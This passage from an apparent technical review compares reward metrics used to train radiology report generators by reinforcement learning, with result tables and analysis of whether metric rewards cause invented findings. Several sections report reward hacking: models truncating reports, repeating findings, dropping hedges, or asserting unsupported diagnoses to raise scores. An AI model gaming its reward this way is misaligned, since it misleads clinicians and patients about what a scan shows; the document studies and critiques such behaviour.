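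The chosen and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9%, but Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO magnified a small preference for long answers. Length also depended on how the team selected the final settings. When it used a version of GREEN that penalises excess length, the DPO reports averaged 69 words.

The next table shows test results after this correction. The last column averages the four common forms of CheXbert F1. CheXagent-2 is a newer, smaller and more accurate model. The team used all 148,000 training examples for it.

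| Model | Metric that picked the pairs | GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | None (before DPO) | 0.249 | 0.856 | 0.479 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | 0.325 | 0.862 | 0.514 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 0.285 | 0.869 | 0.537 |
| CheXagent-2 | None (before DPO) | 0.326 | 0.888 | 0.551 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 0.387 | 0.891 | 0.564 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 0.352 | 0.896 | 0.550 |

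Each metric rose most when it was used to choose the training pairs. CheXbert F1 serves as a held-out metric because it wasn't used to choose either set. For CheXagent, GREEN pairs raised GREEN by 31% but CheXbert F1 by only 7%. BERTScore pairs led to higher CheXbert F1 under all five training methods, although GREEN matches radiologists' judgments more closely. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model exploited GREEN's weaknesses more than BERTScore's. This is plausible, since reports with higher GREEN scores tended to be longer, while those with higher BERTScores did not.

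The result did not hold for CheXagent-2. GREEN pairs gave it the better CheXbert average, and BERTScore pairs brought no gain. CheXagent-2 had also been writing shorter reports than radiologists do. DPO with settings chosen using GREEN lengthened them from 47 words to 61, close to the references' average, so the added length was not necessarily a fault.

The reports did improve in some ways a doctor would notice. In one published example, CheXagent-2 had called most of the lungs clear and missed small effusions on both sides, and the version trained with GREEN pairs reported them. A radiologist marked up the reports for three such cases, in which GREEN pairs seemed to work better than BERTScore pairs, although CheXagent's CheXbert scores were higher with BERTScore pairs. Three hand-picked cases are too few to show which works better, and the team trained each configuration only once.

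### Four rewards for one model

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). They trained a new version of RadVLM by supervised fine-tuning, then ran GRPO on it with four different rewards. In the main setup, each of the 300 training steps used 512 images with eight sampled reports per image, and β was 0.01.

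One of the rewards was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for scoring single texts. It takes the lower of n-gram precision and n-gram recall, so a very short report scores badly. Lower RadCliQ scores are better, so the team used the negative of the score as the reward.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert micro F1 | CheXbert macro F1 | RadGraph F1 (partial) | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
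|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.533 | 0.490 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.291 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.299 | 0.592 | 0.570 | 0.334 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.290 | 0.616 | 0.565 | 0.351 | 0.239 | 0.331 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.298 | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.351 | 0.253 | 0.337 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 (complete) | 0.228 | 0.488 | 0.341 | 0.184 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 1.20 | 93 |

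Training with the RadGraph reward cut the average report to less than half its length and made the model worse on every other metric. CheXbert F1 fell, meaning that the shorter reports agreed less with the references on which conditions were present. Gundersen and colleagues describe this as strong evidence of reward hacking.

The reward did not improve even RadGraph F1 much. The team trained on the complete version of the metric and tested on the partial version, where the score rose only from 0.190 to 0.201. All three other rewards raised it further, including GLEU, which does not treat medical terms differently from other words.

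Training with RadCliQ as the reward improved every score in the table. Some of this was bound to happen, because RadCliQ combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity and other metrics. GREEN rose by about 12%, from 0.291 to 0.327, compared with 36% for RadGraph F1. The GREEN gain is better evidence of improvement, because GREEN was not part of the reward and works quite differently. Repetition is unlikely to explain the gains, because the reports became shorter.

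Training with GLEU, which measures only word overlap, as the reward produced the best GREEN score. Gundersen and colleagues caution that GLEU and BERTScore may have beaten RadCliQ on GREEN partly because they led to longer reports. Length cannot explain their gains over the starting model, though, because its reports were just as long.

Training on RadCliQ helped less with rare findings. It raised macro F1 from 0.305 to 0.334, still well below LLaVA-Rad (0.392) and CheXagent-2 (0.387) in the team's own tests.

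The team also applied the RadCliQ reward to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, without any supervised fine-tuning on X-ray reports. Its RadGraph F1 rose from 0.108 to 0.225, higher than that of the fine-tuned RadVLM before reinforcement learning. But its macro F1 rose only from 0.204 to 0.223, and stayed far below RadVLM's 0.305. The model apparently learned the radiologists' vocabulary and the common findings much more readily than the rare findings.

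### REVA-PO: BLEU-4 against clinical rewards

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues published a direct comparison of BLEU-4 and two clinical rewards. Their starting model had learned from radiologists' reports, and a separate image classifier gave it a list of likely conditions. They then trained the model with REVA-PO, a modified form of GRPO, on 10,000 MIMIC-CXR examples, sampling four reports for each.

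The first clinical reward was label F1, with labels from the older rule-based program that CheXbert imitates. Training with this reward collapsed early in every attempt. The paper attributes the collapse to large differences in reward among reports on the same image, which made the updates erratic. One wrong label can greatly change the F1 of a single report, but GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so large differences do not by themselves produce large updates. The explanation may therefore be incomplete.

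RadGraph F1 as a reward was stable but brought little:

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Label precision | Label recall | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

The BLEU-4 reward did better on every score in this table and also raised RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. Precision rose more than recall, so the gain in label F1 did not come from naming more conditions at random.

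A reward for four-word phrases can improve the labels because reports by one model for one patient share much of their style, so a difference in BLEU-4 more often reflects a difference in content. Guo and colleagues checked how often BLEU-4 and label F1 agreed about the model's own samples. Before reinforcement learning, the two scores agreed on whether a report was above or below its group's average 75.6% of the time, and the same report out of four ranked best on both 61.9% of the time. After it, these figures were 80.5% and 78.2%. The list of likely conditions may also have helped, since a model that names a listed condition in the usual words gains on both scores.

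The rise after training is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked. But reinforcement learning often makes a model's samples more alike, so several reports may tie for best on both scores. A program that always picks the first of them will then choose the same report for each score and count this as agreement.

The setup of the comparison also favours BLEU-4. Every three epochs (passes through the training examples), REVA-PO returns to the checkpoint with the best validation score and continues from there. That score is the sum of BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR (another wording metric) and RadGraph F1, with RadGraph F1 weighted at only 0.1. If the RadGraph run used the same rule, it kept returning to checkpoints chosen mostly for their wording scores rather than for RadGraph F1.

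The gap between the two rewards is also not large compared with the effects of other training choices. With BLEU-4 as the reward, replacing the variable drift penalty with a constant one lowered label F1 from 0.506 to 0.484, almost as much as switching to the RadGraph reward did. Training collapsed after about 6,000 steps when the model was not returned to its best checkpoint along the way.

Guo and colleagues defend BLEU-4 using only other automatic metrics. They give an example in which a string of repeated keywords scores higher on RadGraph F1 than a sound report, but they include no radiologist ratings of the reports that the two rewards produced. Their results show that rewarding BLEU-4 can raise agreement with the references' labels. Only readers with access to the X-rays could judge whether the reports also described the images more accurately.

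### Why RadGraph rewards give conflicting results

At least four experiments have used RadGraph F1 as a reward, with results ranging from a large gain to severe damage. The fourth is ARIVE, the 2026 system by Huang and colleagues. The label F1 scores below use different label sets, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | RadGraph version | Other training objectives | Drift weight β | Label F1 before and after |
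|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delbrouck and colleagues | Partial | BERTScore, next-word loss | None | 0.448 → 0.622 |
| Delbrouck and colleagues | Complete | BERTScore, next-word loss | None | 0.448 → 0.514 |
| Gundersen and colleagues | Complete | None | 0.01 | 0.490 → 0.341 |
| Guo and colleagues | RadGraph F1 | None | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.474 → 0.480 |
| Huang and colleagues | Average of all three | Two CheXbert rewards, a reward for locating body regions | 0.01 | 0.550 → 0.603 |

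Delbrouck and colleagues changed only the version of the score between their two runs, so the version clearly matters. A likely reason is that the complete version favours stock phrases. Under F1, adding a statement raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. With a score near 0.2, that threshold is about 10%. The chance of a match for "No pneumothorax" easily exceeds that, but the chance for a description of an abnormality may not, because its size and location must be linked exactly as in the reference. A model can then raise its score by keeping the safe phrases and dropping the rest, which would explain both the short reports and the lost labels in Gundersen and colleagues' experiment.

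But the complete version did not cause this damage when BERTScore made up half of the reward. BERTScore has a recall term, so it falls when a report leaves out much of the reference. In Gundersen and colleagues' experiment, BERTScore fell from 0.533 to 0.488 under the RadGraph reward, so including it in the reward would have discouraged the shortening. Their RadCliQ run supports this, because RadCliQ also contains RadGraph F1 and worked well.

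The drift penalty may explain why Guo and colleagues saw so little change in either direction. They also left reference reports of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of this training stage, so the model had less to gain from very short reports. The penalty cannot explain every result, because Huang and colleagues gave it the same low weight as Gundersen and colleagues did and had a good result.

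These explanations are tentative because the experiments also differ in their starting models, training data and algorithms. Nobody has yet varied the RadGraph version, the rewards used alongside it and the drift penalty one at a time in the same model.

### Combined rewards in 2026

ARIVE shows how developers now mix rewards. Before it writes the report, the model inspects selected regions of the X-ray and notes its interpretation of each. Three of its four rewards measure how well it locates the regions, how well the labels of its notes match the reference, and how well the labels of its final report match the reference. The fourth is the report's RadGraph F1. The scores have different ranges, so training computes a separate advantage for each within a group of five samples and then averages the four advantages.

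The two label rewards weight each condition in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a condition 16 times rarer than another counts four times as much. When Huang and colleagues removed this weighting, macro F1 on a small test set of abnormal X-rays fell from 0.444 to 0.400, while micro F1 stayed at 0.505.

On MIMIC-CXR, adding the four rewards raised 14-label micro F1 from 0.550 to 0.603, macro F1 from 0.410 to 0.437 and RadGraph F1 from 0.236 to 0.271. The held-out metrics also rose, GREEN from 0.320 to 0.360 and F1 on SRR-BERT's 55 labels from 0.501 to 0.515. Part of the GREEN gain made up for an earlier loss, because a version trained only on finished reports, without the notes or the rewards, had scored 0.335.

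Mixing rewards helps when one score penalises an error that another misses, as BERTScore seems to have done for RadGraph F1, but it doesn't correct a fault that the scores share. In the running example, neither CheXbert F1 nor RadGraph F1 penalises the wrong side heavily, so averaging their advantages still gives +0.88 to the wrong-side report, while the faithful paraphrase gets -0.42.

ARIVE beat Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model, on every clinical metric in the study, but not when a radiologist graded the reports. The radiologist, who saw the X-rays but did not know which system had written which report, graded 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. ARIVE averaged 3.47, Qwen3.5 3.51 and the original reports 3.88. ARIVE had a higher grade than Qwen3.5 in 31 cases and a lower one in 34. A model can therefore lead clearly on the rewarded scores without leading when a radiologist checks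 its reports against the image. The radiologist did not grade ARIVE's reports from before reinforcement learning, so these grades don't show whether the training improved the reports.

In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) used a combined reward to train a system that writes chest CT reports. The system has ten tools, including a disease classifier and a program that outlines organs. It first calls a tool that drafts a report with CT-CHAT, then uses the toolbox to check and revise the draft. The reward adds together an F1 score on 18 conditions, a second F1 score on all abnormal findings, and several terms for sensible tool use. The second F1 score gives half credit for a finding with the right disease but the wrong location.

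The parts of this reward conflicted. Without the term for a coherent sequence of tools, the model stopped following its diagnostic checklist. Including that term from the start discouraged the model from trying new sequences, and the reports got worse. The team therefore introduced it later in training.

On the CT-RATE test set, RadAgent's macro F1 on the 18 conditions was 35% higher than CT-CHAT's, and its micro F1 was 19% higher. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this lead, because the system already beat CT-CHAT on macro F1 before any training. The 18-condition F1 was also part of the reward, and the study has no held-out metric of report quality. Roschewitz and colleagues decided against GREEN because it favoured long reports and could score a list of normal findings well even if it missed the disease. Those are real faults, but without a second measure it is hard to tell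 how much of the gain comes from better detection and how much from learning what the F1 score rewards.

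## Does optimizing these scores cause invented findings?

The argument that metric rewards make models invent findings has four steps:

1. The score does not use the image.
2. A typical statement can earn credit on average even if the image does not support it.
3. Training makes statements that earn credit more likely.
4. The model therefore reports abnormalities that the image does not show.

The first three steps are mostly right, but each needs a qualification, and together these qualifications make the fourth step much less certain than it looks. There is little direct evidence for the fourth step in report writing, and the results are mixed.

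### Step 1: the score does not use the image

The rewards in the previous section compare a report's content with text that a radiologist wrote after looking at the scan. That text carries information about the image, so a model can raise its reward by reading the image more accurately as well as by guessing.

Reference reports also omit findings, which pushes a model to omit them too. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists re-read chest X-rays from Stanford. Where at least one of them thought the finding was present, the original report had left out pleural effusion in 16 of 142 cases, atelectasis in 21 of 55 and cardiomegaly in 14 of 32. These rates are on the high side, because one reader's "probably present" was enough to count. Still, a reward that relies on such reports penalises a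 model for mentioning an enlarged heart that the original radiologist did not.

The team also deleted true findings from 10%, 20% or 30% of positive reports, then ran DPO treating every unmentioned finding as absent. The more reports they altered, the fewer real findings the trained models detected. Incomplete reference reports therefore lead to omissions, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

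### Step 2: typical statements earn credit

Inventing an arbitrary finding usually lowers the score, as the padding test of GREEN showed. A guess raises the expected score only if its chance of matching the reference is above a threshold, and few abnormalities are common enough to reach that threshold without evidence from the image.

"No pneumothorax" is a much safer guess than almost any abnormality. On metrics that give credit for denials, normal statements are therefore the typical statements that score highest, and a model that exploits these metrics will tend to miss disease. CheXbert label F1 is the main exception because it favours reporting too many abnormalities, so it is the reward most likely to produce invented findings, if any reward does.

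### Step 3: training strengthens what earns credit

Scores used as rewards usually rise during training. But GRPO and DPO compare reports on the same image, so they can reinforce different guesses than simply maximising the average score would.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between patients in a group, 40% of whom have an effusion. Half of the reports sampled from the model mention an effusion, and the reports are otherwise identical. Apart from the effusion, each report has one match and one error.

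| | Reference has an effusion (40%) | Reference has none (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN if the report asserts an effusion | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| GREEN if it does not | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GRPO advantage of asserting it | +1 | -1 | -0.20 |

A developer choosing between models by average GREEN score would prefer the one that asserts an effusion for all these patients, but GRPO would train the model to stop asserting it. A correct guess gains 0.33 and a wrong one loses only 0.17, but GRPO divides both by the spread of scores within the group, so they count equally and the more frequent outcome determines what the model learns. DPO gives the same result because it ignores how far apart the two scores in a pair are. In this simple case, both methods reinforce a guess only if it is right more than half the time.

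Real samples also differ in many other ways, and the spread depends mostly on those differences. The size of each gain therefore matters again, which restores the incentive to guess. How close real training runs come to the simple case is unknown.

GRPO compares sampled reports with each other, so it can discourage or reinforce an invented finding only if some of those reports contain it and others don't.

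### Step 4: from credit to invention

The clearest case of a reward producing unsupported claims comes from a task without images. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that diagnose patients from written cases. During training, they learned to suggest rare diseases in every case, and some of their diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. The reward apparently depended on where the correct diagnosis ranked in the model's list, so an extra disease could earn credit and carried little penalty. Most report metrics penalize unsupported findings, so this strategy is less effective in radiology.

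For reports, the precision and recall figures from two of the experiments in the previous section allow a rough count. For every 100 positive items in the references, recall gives the number that the model matched. Dividing recall by precision gives the number it asserted, and the difference between the two is the number without support in the reference. (This assumes that both teams pooled their counts over the test set.)

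| Experiment | Reward | Matched, before and after | Unsupported, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delbrouck and colleagues | Partial RadGraph F1 with BERTScore | 16 → 30 | 43 → 59 |
| Guo and colleagues | RadGraph F1 | 43 → 44 | 39 → 39 |
| Guo and colleagues | BLEU-4 | 43 → 46 | 39 → 34 |

The items in the first row are words that RadGraph marks as present, and those in the other two are condition labels, so only changes within a row are comparable. In Delbrouck and colleagues' experiment, the number of unsupported words rose by about a third even though precision improved, because the trained model's reports contained many more words marked as present. Some of the unsupported words are synonyms of words in the reference, and others are normal descriptions such as "clear", which RadGraph also counts as present. The rise therefore doesn't measure invented diseases, but it shows that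 better precision doesn't guarantee fewer unsupported statements per report. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the number of unsupported labels stayed level under one reward and fell by about a tenth under the other.

Delbrouck and colleagues' model also lost its hedging, and turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" is a modest kind of invention.

### Four outcomes that are easily confused

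Papers often use "reward hacking" for several different failures, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

| Outcome | What goes wrong in the report | Where reward training has produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | It states the same finding again | DPO with pairs chosen by GREEN; a reward for location alone |
| Truncation | It becomes very short | GRPO with complete RadGraph F1 |
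| Template reports | It contains stock normal sentences and omits the disease | Not clearly shown; the known cases come from other causes |
| Invented findings | It asserts an abnormality that is not there | Text-only diagnosis; only indirect evidence in radiology reports |

CheXalign is the main example of repetition, and RadVLM of truncation. Gundersen and colleagues did not report how many patients received the same truncated text, a count that would test whether the text was a template. The clearest template reports so far came from the CT models in Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' study, but they were not traced to any metric reward.

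*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to documenting a reward that produces false statements in reports. Its model reasons about regions of the X-ray before it writes the report. When the reward covered only location, the model placed its findings well but duplicated them. When the reward covered only the facts, the model gave correct findings but attached them to the wrong regions, and it scored lower than with no reward. A real finding in the wrong place resembles candidate C in the running example, which omits one effusion and invents another.

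The distinction also matters when choosing a fix. A length penalty should reduce repetition, but it strengthens the incentive to truncate reports and doesn't penalize an invented disease in a short report.

### Atelectasis and hysterectomies

Some models' claims follow habit much more than the scan. Corbière and colleagues checked how often two CT models asserted atelectasis on CT-RATE:

| Model | When the reference reports atelectasis | When the reference does not |
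|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 57% | 49% |
| NV-Reason-CT | 47% | 11% |

CT-CHAT reported atelectasis only 1.2 times as often in patients whose reference report included it as in other patients, compared with 4.3 times for NV-Reason-CT. CT-CHAT did no better on emphysema, which it reported in 65% of patients whose reference report included it and 58% of the rest, or on lung nodules (64% and 60%).

These figures also show that label F1 is a poor measure of how much a model uses the image. If a quarter of the references reported atelectasis, 28% of CT-CHAT's claims of atelectasis would be right, barely more than the 25% expected from picking patients at random. Its F1 for that label would be 0.38, slightly below the 0.40 scored by a program that reported atelectasis for every patient.

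Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, is a more extreme example. It reported a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the scans in its test set. The rate was 86% among patients whose reference report describes a prostate, and 76% among such patients in a second dataset, AMOS-MM. Surgical removals that the reference report contradicted or did not support made up over 90% of Merlin's significant unsupported claims.

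These inventions are weak evidence that metric rewards cause models to invent findings. Corbière and colleagues do not describe how the developers trained the two models, but both seem to have learned by supervised fine-tuning on text from radiologists' reports, with no metric as a reward. If so, the results show how strongly a model's learned expectations can override the scan even when it was trained only to predict the next word.

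The expected-score argument does not explain the hysterectomies reported in men either, because no metric that compares findings would give credit for one. Reward training might even have reduced them if the model sometimes left the hysterectomy out, since a report without it would score higher.

### Does reward training weaken the use of the image?

If rewards teach a model to rely more on habit and less on the image, its output should depend less on the image after training than before. Several 2026 studies tested this by removing or changing the image. They all used questions with short answers, so none shows directly whether the same happens when a model writes a report.

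*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, March 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. One was the original. The other two had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. The team tested them on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, asking each question with its own image, with a plain grey image and with a "shuffled" image.

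In July, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, reported on the same three models and added a test with no image at all:

| Model | Accuracy, own image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image | Answers that changed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Rewarded on text-only questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
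| Rewarded on questions with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 39.8% |

After reward training on questions with images, the model changed its answer less often than the original model did when the image changed. It also did almost as well with no image as with the right one. Both results suggest that training weakened its use of the image.

The grey-image test suggests otherwise. Replacing the real image with a grey one lowered the original model's score by 13.0 points and the image-trained model's by 12.5, nearly the same amount. The original model also did worse with no image than with a grey one, perhaps because it sometimes declined to answer when nothing was attached. Part of the trained model's 20-point advantage without an image may therefore come from answering more often.

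The two papers should count as one experiment, because their corresponding figures agree to within rounding, but they describe the shuffling differently. The March paper says each question got a random image from the same benchmark, while the July paper says the team cut the question's own image into small squares and rearranged them. An unchanged answer is more worrying if the image was replaced, since a scrambled scan may still contain some of the evidence. Even with another patient's scan, though, the right answer to a yes-or-no question is often the same.

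In the March paper, the share of responses that described something visual in their explanation but gave the same answer after the images were shuffled rose from 38% in the original model to 43% in the image-trained model. Those answers did not depend on the image, though the descriptions may still have been accurate.

### What the reward requires

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, isolated the effect of training images by running GRPO on geometry problems with real diagrams for some models and plain grey images for others. They then tested all the models with real diagrams. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained on real diagrams gained 23.8 points over a starting accuracy of 17.5%, and the model trained on grey images gained 12.5 points, or 52% as much. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on grey images gained 78% as much as the one trained on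 real diagrams.

Much of the gain therefore came from something other than better reading of diagrams. But training on grey images did not teach the models to ignore diagrams. When the team removed the diagrams at test time as well, these models did little better than the untrained one.

More worryingly, a score can rise while a visual skill gets worse, as happened in longer runs. After 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on the geometry problems had risen to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in another. But the models' success at finding a named point in two versions of a plot and reading its coordinate correctly in both fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%.

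Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, found that removing images hardly lowered the accuracy of a model trained with GRPO. With DAPO, a related training method, removing images raised accuracy by 3.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems. In Ye and colleagues' geometry tests, by contrast, removing the diagrams greatly lowered accuracy, probably because the benchmarks differ in how many questions a model can answer from the text alone. These tests compare trained models with and without images, so they do not show whether training caused the problem.

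Ye and colleagues then kept the same kind of reward but changed the task to questions about generated plots, such as "Which labeled point has the smallest y-coordinate?", which a model can't answer without the image. Training on these raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a point and reading its coordinate from 42.5% to 87.5% on new, more crowded plots. Training on grey images produced almost none of this gain. In these experiments, the effect of the reward depended on whether a model could earn it without the image.

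Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, found something similar with real X-rays. They trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, which received only the checklist, judged whether a sentence from a report was true, and the first model earned a reward of 1 if that judgment matched the report's label. The training X-rays came in pairs whose labels differed only on the finding in the sentence. A checklist filled in without using the image would lead to the right judgment for one X-ray and the wrong one for the other, so guessing gave no advantage.

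The team tested the model on 273 such pairs from new patients, using a score that is 0 for a model that ignores the image and 100 for a perfect one. Training raised the score from 3.3 to 15.9 under a rule-based check, and from 2.2 to 14.0 when MedGemma judged the sentences. Neither check was used as the training reward. Most of the differences still went undetected, and only the rule-based check stayed within the team's limit for wrongly rejecting true sentences. The labels also came from reports, not from a fresh reading of the X-rays. But the gain is hard to explain unless training improved the model's use of the image.

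Report writing falls between these tasks. A model can earn much of a word-overlap or RadGraph reward by writing sentences about normal findings that fit many patients, without examining the scan closely. It gains more from examining the scan when it must decide whether to mention an effusion, at least if it can sometimes detect one.

### Contrary evidence and other causes

Report models often improve on metrics that were not used as their reward, as RadVLM did on GREEN after training with RadCliQ. *SDR* (2026) compared several rewards on three models. A reward based on Chamfer distance, which matches each item in one set with its nearest neighbour in the other, did best on average. On the ReXGradient collection, it scored highest on BERTScore, RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and COMET, a metric from machine translation. Such broad gains make it unlikely that the model only learned one metric's quirks.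 But all four metrics compare texts, so a model could also raise its scores by better learning which findings usually occur together, without reading the X-ray any more closely.

Invented findings also arise without a metric reward. Suppose a model cannot detect effusions but has learned from supervised fine-tuning that 40.4% of reports report one. If it samples its words from those probabilities, it will assert an effusion in 40.4% of its reports, and 59.6% of those claims will be false. About 24% of all its reports would contain an invented effusion. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, the same model would never report one. A weak image encoder and the decoding setting can therefore strongly affect how often a model invents findings, even before reinforcement learning begins.

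Reference reports that mention things the image cannot show also cause invented findings. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* describes invented comparisons with earlier scans, for example. A metric reward does not create this behaviour, but it may reinforce it whenever the reference contains the same phrase.

### An experiment that would isolate the reward

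To separate the reward's effect from these other causes, researchers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A second copy of the original model should get the same amount of extra supervised fine-tuning on the same patients, so that more training alone cannot explain a difference. All three versions would write reports with the same decoding setting, once from the patient's own X-ray and once from another patient's. Radiologists would then count invented findings, omissions and repetitions separately, seeing the X-rays but not knowing which version wrote each report.

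If the reward strengthens the model's habit of writing plausible wording regardless of the image, the trained model should invent more findings on the real X-rays, and its reports should change less when the X-rays are swapped. If the reward improves image reading, the opposite should happen. A report that is cut short could also contain fewer invented findings because it asserts less, so omissions need to be counted separately.

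Kobayashi and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They compared three report generators before and after GRPO with RadCliQ as the reward. One of their test sets had 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled from the images. Gains were inconsistent across conditions, but the test covered only three conditions and did not swap images. They also trained on a fixed set of reports written in advance, which they say may understate what GRPO can do.

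The full experiment would need more patients than most reader studies include. Corbière and colleagues counted about 0.6 unsupported or misstated significant claims per report for the best models on MIMIC-CXR. If such errors occur independently, the experiment would need roughly 600 to 700 patients, each with a report from each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth change in that rate. Comparing reports on the same patient could lower that number, but a study of 100 reports would probably miss the effect.

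## Changes to scores and training that have been tested

Researchers have tested several changes that each target one fault, such as excess length or a score that ignores the image, and leave the others in place. They have so far used some of the most interesting changes only to train models to answer questions or fill in checklists, so the effect on written reports is unknown.

### Dividing the score by length

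When Hein and colleagues chose training settings by GREEN, the model's reports filled up with repetition. Their remedy is length-controlled GREEN:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(v,\,1)}$$

Here v is the number of words in the candidate report divided by the number in the reference. A report twice as long as its reference loses half its score. The correction does not change the score of a report shorter than its reference, so it does not encourage truncation.

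The team lacked the computing power to build new preference pairs and train again. It used the corrected score only to choose among the settings it had already tried:

| Training method | Words per report, settings chosen by GREEN | Words per report, settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
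| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

Changing the score used for selection shortened the DPO reports far more than adding a length penalty to the training loss did. For comparison, the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. IPO, KTO and ORPO are methods related to DPO.

Report length still accounted for part of the gain. On Stanford reports, which supplied none of the preference pairs, the DPO model chosen using the corrected score improved by 30% on plain GREEN but by 10% on length-controlled GREEN.

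The correction is also crude for single reports. In the running example, the faithful paraphrase has 20 words and its reference has 10, so its score falls from 1.00 to 0.50. Candidate D, with the invented pneumonia, has 14 words and falls from 0.75 to 0.54, so the faithful paraphrase now ranks last. Short references exaggerate this effect, but they are common for healthy patients.

The correction also does not address short invented findings. If candidate D had "Right lower lobe pneumonia" in place of "Heart size is normal", it would be exactly as long as the reference, so it would lose nothing for length.

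### Scoring a report against the image

A metric that controls for length still compares two texts. One alternative is to give a judge model the X-ray along with the candidate report, but a model that has both may rely on the text. *ModaLens* (2026) describes a test in which MedGemma answered 14 questions about each of 3,199 MIMIC-CXR cases, first with the right X-ray and then with a different one, usually from the same patient. Switching the X-ray changed 20.9% of the answers when the model didn't have the radiologist's report, and 4.3% when it did. Many answers should stay the same for two X-rays of one patient, but the report reduced the changes by about four fifths.

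RadRef, a metric that Schwartz and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps the two apart and needs no reference report:

1. MedGemma receives the X-ray but not the report. For each of 69 findings, it answers whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two answers protects against a model that tends to say yes. A second model, RadVLM, writes five free descriptions, which set a minimum. If four of the five mention an effusion, its probability is at least 0.8.
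2. GPT-4o-mini receives the report but not the X-ray, and marks each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned.
3. A formula compares the two results.

If I is the probability from the first step, the score for one finding is

$$s = \begin{cases} I - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{if the report asserts it} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - I & \text{if the report denies it} \\ 0 & \text{if the report does not mention it} \end{cases}$$

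Under RadRef, asserting a finding raises the score only if its probability is above 75%. Under GREEN the threshold is never above 50%, so RadRef discourages guessing more. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the examination and to those the image model predicts with high confidence. It then divides the total by the best score attainable for that X-ray, apart from a further reduction for uncertain findings.

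In the paper's worked example, the image model gave a pleural effusion a probability of 0.80, a widening of the middle of the chest 0.36, and a pneumothorax 0.02. The radiologist's report asserted the effusion, MAIRA-2's left it out and asserted the widening, and both denied a pneumothorax. Over all findings, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's 0.04. Each report got 0.08 for denying a pneumothorax, but the radiologist's got only 0.01 for asserting the effusion, because 0.80 is barely above the threshold.

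On ReXVal, RadRef ranked pairs of reports for the same patient in the same order as the radiologists did 73.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON. But these figures leave out ties, and RadRef gave both reports the same score in 38% of pairs.

A second test is more informative because two radiologists graded its 100 reports, written by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad, against the X-rays. The table shows how often each metric ranked two reports in the same order as a radiologist did; guessing would give 50%. A false finding here is any claim that the X-ray does not support, including calling an abnormal structure normal. The RadRef-FF version counts only assertions with a probability below 25%.

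| Source of the ranking | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef | 64.1% | 53.0% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| RadRef-FF | – | – | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| GREEN | 61.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| CRIMSON | 63.1% | 49.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
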